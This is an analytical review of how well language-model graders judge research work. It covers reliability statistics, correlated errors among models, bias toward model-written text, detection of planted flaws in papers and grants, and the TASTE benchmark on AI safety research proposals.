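GPT-5.4-mini, the study's main grader, passed the study's reliability test on human-written answers but failed it on AI-written ones. Its correlation with the reviewers' average was .76 on human-written answers and .64 on AI-written ones, and its kappa for pass/fail decisions fell from .60 to .40. The reviewers agreed with each other about equally well on both kinds of answer (the intraclass correlation was .69 for AI-written answers and .71 for unaided human ones), so disagreement among them doesn't explain the drop. Range restriction is also an unlikely explanation, since it would have lowered the reviewers' agreement too.

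However, the samples are very small. With 15 AI-written answers, the 95% interval around .64 runs from about .2 to .9. Each reviewer graded only 7 to 11 of these answers, so an equally good grader was less likely to pass than on the human-written ones, which probably explains why Opus 4.7 failed. On AI-written answers, it was at least as close to the other reviewers as the reviewer it would replace in 64% of comparisons, averaged over the five reviewers, up from 54% on human-written answers. The figure fell from 62% to 41% for GPT-5.4-mini, and also fell for the other four graders. The results suggest a real decline for most of the six graders, but not all.

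Gemini 3.1 Pro's leniency is clearer. It scored AI-written answers 18 points higher than the reviewers did and human-written ones 7 points higher, so using it to compare models with people would give the models an undeserved advantage of about 11 points. The average score won't always reveal a problem, though. GPT-5.4-mini's average stayed close to the reviewers' on both kinds of answer, but it was worse at telling good answers from bad ones when they were AI-written.

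This evidence comes from law, where the graders also had an expert's solution to compare each answer with. A research proposal has no such solution, which could make the problem worse, but no one seems to have run the same replacement test on human-written and AI-written research. *LLM-REVal* (2025) comes close to part of that test. Its model reviewers scored AI-written papers higher than matched human-written ones. In the 15 pairs where they favored the AI-written paper most, human annotators chose the human-written paper in 56.7% of judgments and the AI-written one in 33.3%. Selecting these pairs probably exaggerates how often the models and people disagree.

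Agents4Science, a conference for papers with AI authors, used graders in this way. According to *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025), the organizers refined the instructions for three model reviewers until their scores correlated as well as possible with human scores on ICLR papers from 2022 and 2025. The models then scored the AI-written submissions, and human experts reviewed only the 79 papers whose scores averaged at least 4.0. Because this cutoff narrowed the range of model scores, it would lower any correlation between model and expert scores on those 79 papers. And since no expert reviewed the rest, we can't tell from the results how many good papers the models rejected.

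## Can model graders agree with one another and still be wrong?

Model graders can agree and still be wrong, and adding more models doesn't correct a mistake they all make. When two models and two experts compared research questions, the models mostly preferred the AI-written ones, while the experts mostly preferred the human-written ones. Automatic reviewers also missed most of the errors that researchers planted in papers and grant proposals, although those tests used small or older models. Experts are an imperfect standard too. When researchers asked experts which of two AI methods would work better, the majority vote was right about half the time.

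### How a shared bias raises the coefficient

As noted earlier, a bias that all graders share becomes part of the universe score. To see how much this matters, write the score that model $m$ gives item $i$ as

$$X_{im} = \mu + q_i + b_i + e_{im}$$

where $q_i$ is the item's real quality, $b_i$ is a bias that every model shares, such as extra credit for polished prose, and $e_{im}$ is the error that differs between models. If the three are unrelated, the generalizability coefficient and the correlation between a single score and real quality are

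$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_q + \sigma^2_b}{\sigma^2_q + \sigma^2_b + \sigma^2_e} \qquad\qquad r = \frac{\sigma_q}{\sqrt{\sigma^2_q + \sigma^2_b + \sigma^2_e}}$$

Suppose that quality and error each have a variance of 0.5. Without any bias, the coefficient is .50 and the correlation with quality is .71. A shared bias with a variance of 0.5 raises the coefficient to .67 but lowers the correlation to .58. Averaging over a very large number of models would bring the coefficient close to 1, while the correlation with quality could never exceed .71. (A bias that favored the weaker items would partly cancel the real differences, and could lower the coefficient instead.)

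Shared leniency, by contrast, adds the same amount to every item's score. It changes neither the generalizability coefficient nor the dependability coefficient, since the study contains no stricter model for comparison. The ranking also stays the same, but if every model is a point too generous, work that deserves a 2 meets a pass mark of 3. All the graders in the survey of scientists avoided low scores, so consulting a second one would not have revealed their leniency.

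### Nine models, two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much the mistakes of different models overlap. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether one sentence implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. The gold label was the majority view of 100 people. If the errors of two models have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, then $k$ models are worth

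$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. The correlation was .39, so the nine models were worth only 2.2 votes, and no number of similar models would be worth more than 2.6. Their majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. All nine gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and about 29 of those answers were wrong. With independent errors, there would have been almost none.

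Some of these errors may be defensible, because Kohli deliberately included sentence pairs on which people disagreed. But the panel was also worth about two votes when the models chose the better of two chatbot answers. Better models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes.

No one seems to have calculated the number of effective votes for graders of research. The nearest evidence is that AI reviews of the same paper resemble one another more than human reviews do. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) puts the difference at 9% to 10%, based on simulations and real reviews from ICLR 2026. The similarity could come from shared mistakes or from real flaws that every model found.

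### Two experts and two models

*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) tested model graders on research questions, which are simpler to judge than full proposals. The researchers used models to reconstruct the questions behind recent computer science papers, then had GPT-5.5 write five questions from the same background literature. For 50 of the human questions, two experts and two models judged whether the human question or the best AI question was less obvious. The experts didn't know which question came from the AI.

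| Grader | AI question less obvious | Human question less obvious | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The experts gave the same verdict on 60% of the pairs and the models on 52%, but an expert and a model agreed on only 22% to 40%. Each grader's overall preference between AI and human questions explains nearly all of this pattern. Given the percentages in the table, chance alone would produce agreement of 49% between the experts, 47% between the models, and 19% to 36% between an expert and a model. The two models agreed little more than chance would predict on *which* AI questions were better than their human counterparts. A funder that used the second model to confirm the first would have learned little about any particular question.

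Comparing the best of five AI questions with a single human question may explain part of the models' preference. A grader that scored all six at random, without ties, would put an AI question first five times out of six, or 83%, which is almost exactly Gemini's rate. This design can't explain why the experts preferred the human questions, because it can only favor the AI questions. But if the experts saw one preselected AI question while the models scored all five, the two groups' percentages aren't fully comparable.

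The experts often described the AI questions as narrow, with many amounting to a small change to one background paper. Sinhahajari and colleagues asked the same two models which question was less tied to a single source, and the models chose the human question in 82% and 90% of pairs. The models could apparently detect narrowness but didn't count it as evidence of obviousness. Adding narrowness to the rubric could therefore correct their overall preference. It might not help with individual questions, because the models' verdicts on narrowness matched the experts' verdicts on obviousness about as often as expected by chance, given that both mostly picked the human question.

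In a second round, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the AI questions, using a prompt that encouraged broader ones. Both experts still preferred the human questions, by 62% to 24% and 56% to 36%. Gemini chose its own questions by 50% to 22%, but DeepSeek's choices were almost evenly split (40% to 38%). So how strongly models favor AI-written questions depends on the questions and the grader.

### A taste for model-written text

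*LLM-REVal* found a similar preference when models reviewed whole papers. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed 100 human-written ICLR submissions and AI-written papers on the same topics. All three scored the AI-written papers higher, by 0.14 to 0.33 points on a ten-point scale, and accepted them at rates 9 to 24 percentage points higher. But nobody had run the experiments in the AI-written papers; a model had predicted the results, and the researchers capped the reported improvements at those in the matching human papers. A grader that sees only the text can't easily tell such results from real ones.

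The human check described earlier is weaker evidence that the models were wrong, because it included only 30 judgments and its result could easily be chance. Rewriting experiments are more informative because they keep the content fixed. When a model polished 40% of the text of human-written papers, their average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* reports that scores rose by 0.45 points when a model restyled papers. Clearer writing may deserve some credit, but a funder that cares about the research itself would not want prose to decide close cases.

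Length doesn't explain the preference in *LLM-REVal*, because the AI-written papers were shorter than the human ones. Length may still matter for proposals, since longer write-ups received higher soundness scores in *InsightPro*.

Self-preference, the tendency of a model to favor its own output, doesn't explain the pattern well either. DeepSeek models wrote the AI papers in *LLM-REVal*, but DeepSeek V4 Pro favored them by only 0.17 points, compared with 0.33 for GPT-5.5. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) likewise found that models prefer model-written text, with no detectable extra preference for their own. Models may give higher ratings to text they find predictable, whichever model wrote it, an explanation that *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) takes from earlier research.

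Other researchers do find self-preference on general tasks. *Play Favorites* (2025) found it in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not in some weaker models. Self-preference is difficult to measure because a strong model's own answers may actually be better, and *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticizes early studies for not separating bias from justified preference. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), three models decided whether AI-written reviews had found errors planted in papers, and they didn't favor reviews by models from their own family. That question was fairly factual, so it left less room for taste than a judgment of quality would.

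A funder can reduce self-preference by using models from several companies as graders. If each model favors only its own proposals, the preference appears in a G-study as an item-by-model interaction, which averaging across models dilutes. But if all the models favor model-written text, averaging their scores doesn't remove that preference.

Graders can also share a bias against a subject. *LLM-REVal* matched papers on the limitations and risks of AI, such as studies of fairness and adversarial attacks, with papers that proposed new methods. Human reviewers had given the matched papers the same scores, but all three models scored the papers on limitations and risks 0.31 to 0.48 points lower. The human reviewers may have been too generous to those papers, but a funder that relied on the models would support less of this work than one that relied on people.

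### Planted errors

Planting an error in a paper gives a test a correct answer that doesn't depend on an overall opinion of the paper. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, used a model to damage the reasoning in 133 accepted AI papers. Some edits presented a correlation as a cause, and others weakened a result until it no longer supported the conclusion. Human checkers judged that 90% of the edits they examined made the paper less sound. Twelve automatic reviewers then reviewed the originals, the damaged copies and copies with harmless changes such as British spelling.

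For all 12, the damage did not affect the score, the tone or the number of comments about soundness significantly more than the harmless changes did. To confirm that their method could detect an effect, Dycke and Gurevych simulated a reviewer that mentioned each flaw and lowered its score. For this reviewer, the difference was clear on all three measures.

A reviewer could still mention a flaw without changing its score much. *ProReviewer* (2026) checked for such mentions in reviews of 115 of the damaged papers. Three prompted systems built on Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, listed the planted error as a weakness in 15% to 21% of the papers. A much smaller model trained to investigate papers step by step did so in 27%. It sometimes recorded an error in its notes but left it out of the final review, so part of the problem is deciding what to report.

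In *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, Thorne, James and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with six real applications to a UK research council. They applied 42 kinds of damage, such as inflating the budget, removing key staff or compressing the timetable. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, reviewed the damaged applications in three ways. The table gives detection rates, with half credit for partial matches, and the intraclass correlation between repeated reviews.

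| Method | Damage detected | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|
| One review of the whole proposal | 17% | .14 |
| Separate reviews of groups of sections | 29% | .50 |
| Five personas and a chair | 17% | .11 |

The personas included a cost analyst and a skeptic about methods, but all were the same model. Giving the model different roles used far more computation without improving detection. Reviewing by section improved consistency and detection, although it still missed about 70% of the damage.

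The model's detection rate depended heavily on the kind of damage. It detected 41% of the mismatches between a proposal and the funding call, but only 6% of the damage to clarity, and it never detected that an acronym's explanation was missing. Thorne and colleagues suggest that models fill in such gaps from context instead of flagging them. A grader that fills in the gaps in an unclear proposal may therefore give no warning that a human panel won't understand it.

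Neither Dycke and Gurevych nor Thorne and colleagues had people review the damaged texts, so a human reviewer's detection rate is unknown. A person might also leave a missing acronym out of a review. Newer and larger models may do better, and more specific instructions may help. *FLAWS* (2025) reports that GPT-4 found more flaws in 13 test papers when asked to look for errors than when asked for a review. *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025) reports that models found the planted errors in 7 of the 13. A funder could therefore run a separate search for errors before asking for a score.

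### Scores before and after the experiments

Planted errors test only whether a grader notices known flaws. To find out whether good scores predict good research, someone has to carry out the ideas. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea written by either an expert or a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each on the experiments and wrote short papers about the results. Human experts scored the ideas beforehand and the papers afterward, without knowing where the ideas came from.

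| Score out of 10 | Human ideas before | AI ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 5.78 | 4.90 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 5.65 | 4.48 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 6.00 | 4.78 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 5.38 | 3.97 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every criterion before they were tested, and lower on every criterion afterward. The final difference could be due to chance, but the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores. When reviewers scored the ideas alone, they often assumed that the method would work. Once they had results, they also noticed weak baselines, unsuitable metrics and high computing costs. A model grader that matched the experts perfectly at the idea stage would have overrated the AI ideas too.

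Overall scores from before and after the experiments were almost unrelated, with correlations of −.09 for AI ideas and .16 for human ideas. The samples are too small to rule out a moderate relationship, since the 95% interval for the AI ideas runs from about −.5 to .3. The later scores are still opinions, except those for effectiveness, which reviewers based on the results.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested models against benchmark results, which don't depend on reviewers. They collected pairs of methods with the same goal from published papers and recorded which method in each pair had done better on most benchmarks. The models had to predict the winner from descriptions without results. Each of the 1,585 test pairs included a method published after the main model's training data ended.

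GPT-4.1 was right on 51.9% of the pairs, and other general-purpose models did about as well. Wen and colleagues call this no better than guessing. But a prediction counted as correct only if the model picked the winner in both orders, so guessing independently each time would score 25%, as in *Tampered ML*. A model with no insight could still score 50% if it guessed once per pair and kept that guess in both orders. A model with some skill could also get GPT-4.1's score if it often changed its pick when the order changed.

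Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and letting it search earlier papers raised its accuracy to 77%. It had only a slight bias toward longer descriptions. As with the grader trained on scientists' preferences, the text contained useful information that the model hadn't used when it was only prompted. But this grader was trained on results rather than experts' opinions, so it didn't have to learn their mistakes.

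Wen and colleagues also compared the trained system with 25 experts on 45 pairs, with five experts judging each pair. The majority of the experts was right on 22 pairs, about half, and the system was right on 29. Individual experts agreed with their group's majority 75% of the time, little more than chance. Five people flipping coins would agree with their majority 69% of the time, because each vote helps to decide the majority. A difference of seven pairs is too small to establish that the system is better, and its 21 correct predictions out of 33 on unpublished ideas could also be luck.

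### When the expert is wrong

If experts make this many mistakes, a grader that disagrees with them will sometimes be right. Suppose that a grader is right about a yes/no question with probability $g$ and an expert with probability $h$, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree, the probability that the grader is right is

$$\frac{g(1-h)}{g(1-h) + h(1-g)}$$

If an expert is right 80% of the time, a grader is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, the grader would be right in 27% of their disagreements. With the accuracies from the 45 pairs, the trained system would be right in about 65% of disagreements. If the grader and the expert share a bias, their errors are no longer independent, and their agreement is weaker evidence that either is right.

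Graders may be most useful for finding specific errors that reviewers missed. *FLAWS* cites controlled studies in which expert reviewers missed major errors and recommended accepting flawed papers. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that leading reasoning models did well at finding critical errors in real papers, and *To Err Is Human* (2025) used a model to look for errors in published AI papers.

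Thorne and colleagues compared their model's comments on two undamaged proposals with those of the original reviewers. Most of the points that only the model raised were valid, and they rarely contradicted the reviewers. Many were about compliance issues such as data protection, which experienced reviewers may have thought too minor to mention. As with the AAAI-26 reviews, the model could make valid points and still misjudge a proposal overall.

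A funder can often settle such a disagreement by asking the grader to name the flaw. Anyone with the right expertise can then check whether a proof contains a gap or a budget exceeds the limit. A low novelty score can be checked this way only if the grader names the earlier work it considers too similar.

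## How well do models judge AI safety research proposals?

Models have so far done poorly at judging AI safety proposals. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), 19 models predicted which of two proposals an experienced safety researcher preferred. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, while other researchers' scores matched the same labels an estimated 77% of the time. The benchmark has only 92 pairs, all chosen because one researcher had a clear and confident preference. Before this selection, researchers agreed about as often as expected by chance.

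### Where the proposals come from

Baig and colleagues carried out the project as part of the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month fellowship for empirical safety research. They started from 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and AISI had written for the program's fellows. The proposals covered AI control (keeping AI systems harmless even in unfamiliar or hostile situations), model organisms (deliberately building misaligned models to study them) and scalable oversight (supervising models that are more capable than people). Claude Opus 4.6 suggested questions that could have motivated these proposals, and the researchers added more. For each of 45 questions, Opus 4.6 then wrote 80 new proposals, and several rounds of selection cut these to three. This left 135 proposals of a little under 300 words each.

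Opus 4.6 also did the first round of selection, keeping the proposal it rated highest in each batch of four. Later rounds favored proposals that resembled the human-written ones. The remaining proposals were fairly similar in quality, and 72% of the researchers' scores were a 2 or a 3 out of 5. The selection also removed some of the differences that Opus 4.6 could detect, which left fewer for a grader with similar judgment to use. Models might therefore do better on unfiltered proposals.

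### How far the researchers agreed

Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety labeled the proposals. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time safety researcher) and said how confident they were. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Reading and discussing each proposal took about ten minutes in total.

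The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched those of the researchers in the other pair, who hadn't taken part in that researcher's discussion.

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Discussion alone didn't improve agreement. Only confident ratings after discussion agreed clearly more often than chance. Baig and colleagues conclude that future studies should collect confidence ratings and include a discussion, but the evidence for confidence ratings is stronger. Agreement among confident ratings rose from 59% to 68% after discussion, but this could be chance, since there were only 70 comparisons before discussion and 58 after. One researcher supplied 30 of the 58, and their agreement with others in those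 30 was only 2 points higher than across all their ratings before discussion.

Recordings of the discussions show why researchers disagreed. Fable 5 listed causes based on transcript summaries and assigned each of 129 disagreements to one, so the share of disagreements for each cause is approximate.

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will generalize | 23% |
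| Different weight on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

About a third of the disagreements came from misreading, confusing text or missing background, which more time and better writing could reduce. Another 44% came from different expectations or priorities. More time wouldn't necessarily resolve those, because no one yet knows how future AI systems will behave.

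### What the 77% describes

For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the gold label. Four researchers and three possible pairs for each of 45 questions gave about 540 judgments comparing proposals for the same question, but only 19 (3.5%) qualified. Comparing proposals written for different questions added 147 pairs. One proposal appeared in 40 of the resulting 166 pairs, so Baig and colleagues limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92.

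The 77% estimate of how well another researcher would do comes from checking how often the preferred proposal had the higher score, using a score for each proposal from someone in the other discussion pair. When the proposals answered different questions, the two scores could come from different people. A harsh scorer and a lenient one could then reverse the order, so the 77% may be slightly too low. On the 50 pairs for which a single other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out ties, and counting the seven pairs without any usable comparison as half right would lower it to about 75%. Choosing at random which pairs to drop gave estimates from 70% to 82%.

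A perfect grader could score higher than 77%. Suppose that experienced researchers as a group lean toward one proposal in each pair, that the gold label matches this shared preference with probability $a$, and that another researcher's scores match it with probability $v$. If their errors are independent, they agree with probability

$$av + (1-a)(1-v)$$

If $a = v$, 77% agreement implies that both are .87. A grader that always matched the shared preference would then score 87%, or more if the confident researcher is more reliable than the others.

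The labels also come from very few people, with one researcher setting 38 of the 92 and a second setting 27. A model that fails to predict these two people's preferences will score badly even if it would agree with many other safety researchers. The checks against other researchers drew on a more varied group, though, so the labels reflect more than these two people's personal taste.

### Are any of the models better than guessing?

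In the main test, each model was given the researchers' rubric and predicted which of two proposals a particular researcher had scored higher. It answered four times per pair, with the proposals in both orders and with and without the motivating questions, and the average of the four answers determined its prediction. The table shows seven of the 19 models. The second column excludes pairs containing any of the four most common proposals.

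| Grader | All 92 pairs | 52 pairs without common proposals | Different questions (74 pairs), questions shown | Same question (18 pairs), question shown | Same question, question hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 60% | 62% | 69% | 31% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 59% | 52% | 66% | 33% | 53% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 56% | 40% | 60% | 67% | 50% |
| Opus 4.8 | 55% | 50% | 59% | 33% | 44% |
| Opus 5 | 51% | 56% | 52% | 22% | 39% |
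| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 44% | 49% | 28% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 27% | 47% | 22% | 56% |
| Other researchers | 77% | 70% | 76% | 82% | — |

The standard error of Fable 5's score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{92}} = .051$$

which gives a 95% interval of about 50% to 70%. Baig and colleagues describe Fable 5 as narrowly above chance and all the other models as within the range of chance. Even Fable 5's result is weak evidence of skill, because it is the best of 19. If 19 models guessed independently on 92 pairs, the best would score about 60% on average. The scores of all 19 models have a standard deviation of 5.1 points, and pure guessing would produce 5.2. Since different models tend to make similar choices, guessing would probably spread them less than that, so some of the differences may be real. The ranking of the models still means very little.

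The 92 pairs also contain less information than 92 independent pairs would, because four proposals appear in ten pairs each. A model's opinion of one of these proposals can therefore decide ten verdicts. Haiku 4.5, a small model, scored 56% overall because it was right on about three-quarters of the 40 pairs with these proposals. It was right on only 40% of the other 52.

Some models did worse than guessing on those 52 pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 27% and Opus 4.6, which wrote the proposals, scored 29%, while guessing would rarely give less than 36%. These models' judgments apparently differed from the researchers' in a consistent way. Fable 5 scored 62% on the same pairs, and the estimate for other researchers fell to about 70%. With so few pairs, that gap could easily be due to chance. The larger gap on the full set, between 60% and 77%, is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

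Commenters in an online discussion of *TASTE* objected that the researchers had discussed their judgments and the models hadn't. They also objected that ten minutes per proposal, with no web search for the models, was too little for either group. One of the paper's authors granted that "models perform worse than pairs of researchers, after a discussion stage" might be a fairer conclusion. The author also argued that a reasoning model should benefit more from extra thinking time than from a simulated discussion.

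### What changes a model's score

More reasoning effort helped only one model consistently. Fable 5 rose from 48% at low effort to 60% at the maximum, and from 46% to 58% when it scored each proposal separately. Both results used the same proposals and labels, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

Reversing the order of the proposals changed the probability that Qwen3.7-Max gave to its preferred proposal by 25 percentage points on average, the largest change of any model. Its probabilities also moved by 16 points when it was given the same prompt again, so much of the apparent order effect was ordinary variation between runs. Fable 5's probabilities moved by only 4 points in either case. Models that were less sensitive to order tended to be more accurate (the correlation between sensitivity and accuracy was −.46), but 19 models are too few to establish how strong the relationship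 is.

The instructions and examples in the prompt could matter more than the choice of model. The examples were researchers' scores and comments on other proposals. The table gives accuracy on the 92 pairs under five prompts. For the last column, the prompt included the rubric but called for the model's own assessment instead of a prediction of a researcher's.

| Grader | Rubric (main test) | Neither | Examples | Rubric and examples | Own opinion |
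|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 60% | 46% | 54% | 59% | 60% |
| Kimi K3 | 59% | 58% | 65% | 66% | 60% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 56% | 52% | 63% | 64% | 62% |
| Opus 4.8 | 55% | 40% | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| Opus 5 | 51% | 46% | 35% | 41% | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 46% | 53% | 54% | 47% |

In the table, which model judges safety proposals best depends on the prompt. Fable 5 was best only with the main prompt. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, reached 66% with the rubric and examples, and Opus 5 ranged from 35% to 62% across prompts. Picking the best prompt for each model after seeing the results would exaggerate its skill, so the 66% isn't a better estimate of what models can do.

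Examples often led the models to look for simple patterns, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. This wasn't the kind of research judgment Baig and colleagues wanted to measure, so they left examples out of the main test.

When two proposals answered the same motivating question, most models judged them less accurately if they were shown that question. Hiding it raised the average accuracy of five leading models on these pairs from 29% to 47%, which is still only the level of guessing. Hiding the question made no difference on average when the proposals answered different questions. Under the rubric, both researchers and models were supposed to judge the ideas themselves, not how well they answered the question. Yet the models relied mainly on fit with the question in 42% of their explanations for pairs from the same question, compared with 5% for pairs from different questions.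 This is a fault if a team wants the grader to find the most valuable project, but not if the team needs an answer to that question.

The models' novelty judgments may contain useful information that their overall preferences don't reflect. Baig and colleagues separately asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable and more novel. The novelty judgments correlated with the researchers' preferences at .36 to .51, but hardly at all with the models' own overall preferences (−.22 to .12). Those overall preferences instead followed the models' importance judgments (.56 to .83), which correlated only weakly with the researchers' preferences (.07 to .23). A rubric that gives novelty more weight might therefore bring models closer to these researchers, but it would need testing on new proposals because a few proposals account for so many of the pairs.

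Two smaller trials compared AI-written proposals with human ones. In the first, researchers preferred each kind about half the time, but they agreed with one another only about half the time, so the result doesn't show that the two kinds were equally good. In the second, Baig and colleagues entered two AI-written proposals on AI control in the real selection round for the January 2026 fellowship. One ranked last and the other 37th out of 74, and no one noticed that an AI had written them.

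### Judging arguments instead of proposals

Safety research also depends on arguments about questions that no experiment can settle, such as whether a plan for controlling future systems makes sense. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) tested models on criticism of such arguments. They assume that experts who disagree about a conclusion can often still agree on whether an objection to it is good. The dataset pairs short texts on AI safety, philosophy, decision theory and politics with 951 critiques. Experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 on several criteria, including whether it attacks a central point and whether the attack succeeds, and then gave an overall rating.

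One text claims to derive a moral duty from facts alone. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all of her beliefs are true, and it concludes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. A critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". The objection is mistaken because that premise only describes her belief, and the moral claim enters through the second premise. Three experts gave the critique overall scores between 0 and 0.05, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9.

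GPT-5 was the best of the models that Cooper and colleagues tested in 2025. They measured error as the average gap between two sets of ratings, with half of the weight on the overall rating. On 209 critiques that two experts had rated, the experts' ratings were 0.139 apart, while GPT-5's were 0.208 from the main expert's. In comparisons with two other experts, GPT-5's error was 28% and 40% higher than theirs. Turning on extended reasoning made little difference for most models.

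The agreement between experts is encouraging, but the dataset has weaknesses. Cooper rated almost every critique, so a grader's high score mostly reflects agreement with her. Model-written critiques were usually weak and long critiques by the researchers were usually strong, so a grader could also score well by recognizing the style.

In August 2026, Redwood Research and Anthropic published a larger version as part of a combined score, which Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, describe. The index runs from 0 for random guessing to 100, and has three parts:

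- **Rating arguments (60%):** the model rates 1,461 arguments against 560 texts. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the score is the correlation with the experts' average overall rating, multiplied by 100. The estimated ceiling is about 85, because the experts' ratings are noisy.
- **Consistency (20%):** the model's beliefs have to fit together. For example, it shouldn't consider two events together more probable than one of them alone.
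- **Decision theory (20%):** the model answers 407 multiple-choice questions about situations such as cooperating with copies of itself.

Opus 5 scored highest, at 73.6, and the estimated ceiling for the whole index is about 91. The consistency part measures reliability rather than validity. The decision theory questions leave little room to measure further improvement, because Fable 5 answered 98% of them correctly.

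Opus 5 led the index in the same month that it scored 51% on *TASTE*. The two scores use different scales, but they suggest that a model can be good at judging arguments without being good at choosing projects. A grader can often judge an objection from the text alone, but judging a proposal also requires predicting how an experiment will turn out and how much the result will matter. Differing views on these two points caused many of the disagreements among the *TASTE* researchers.

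### Citations, planted flaws and real experiments

Other tests avoid relying on expert preferences. *TastyBench* (2025) used *citation velocity*, the rate at which a paper gains citations. If $C(t)$ is the number of citations after $t$ months, a straight line

$$C(t) = a + bt$$

gives the velocity as its slope $b$. The researchers ranked 38 papers on training language models to reason, which is general AI research and not specifically safety. Models read short descriptions of the methods without results and chose the better project in each pair. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were all about equally bad at predicting the ranking, even when the prompt told them to predict citations. Longer summaries didn't help much.

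This is weak evidence about research judgment. Citations also reflect how famous the authors are and how much computing power they had, and published papers leave out most projects that failed. No one tested people on the same task, so it isn't clear whether experts would have done better.

Models do much better when one proposal contains a definite flaw. In *Tampered ML*, the benchmark of experiments with planted errors, Ebadian and colleagues found that Opus 5 chose the sound version in both presentation orders for 77.9% of pairs, compared with 25% for guessing. They had already removed pairs that some models found easy. When models chose wrongly, they often favored the flawed design because it was more specific or followed common practice. A funder could therefore trust such a model more to check whether an experiment supports its claim than to judge whether the project is worth doing.

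Newer models have also become good at choosing experiments when they can learn from the results. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight machine learning problems. Each model or expert chose which experiments to run, and the same AI coding agent ran them all. The best expert on each problem needed about 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same result (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The problems gave quick, easily checked results, which aren't available for a proposal that hasn't been funded.

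No one seems to have published *TASTE* scores for models released after August 2026, including Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Both may well do better than the models in the original test, especially since GPT-6 Astra came close to experts on AI-written ideas in *InsightPro*. But one *TASTE* author is unsure how far good judgment on easily checked research carries over to research that is hard to check. *TASTE* also has only 92 pairs, so a new model would need to score about 74% for its lead over Fable 5's 60% to be clearly more than chance, though comparing the two models' verdicts pair by pair might give a more precise answer.

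## How should the reliability of a research grader be measured?

The most informative test has several models score the same proposals under several prompt wordings, while at least three experts independently score some of those proposals. The models' scores show how much error comes from the prompt wording, the choice of model and variation between runs. Comparing them with the experts' scores shows whether the grader rewards the same qualities as the experts. Other methods can cut the cost or test for particular biases, but expert ratings are still needed.

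### Setting up the study

A funder considering a model grader for grant proposals first has to decide how it will use the scores. It needs the generalizability coefficient if it will fund the top 20 proposals, or the dependability coefficient if it will reject everything below a pass mark. Next it should choose a rubric by comparing alternatives on proposals outside the test set, because picking the one that does best on the test proposals would exaggerate how well the grader works.

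The funder then draws 100 proposals at random from the kind of applications it will grade, because the coefficients depend on how much the proposals differ in quality. If models wrote some of the applications, the sample needs enough model-written and human-written proposals to analyze each group separately.

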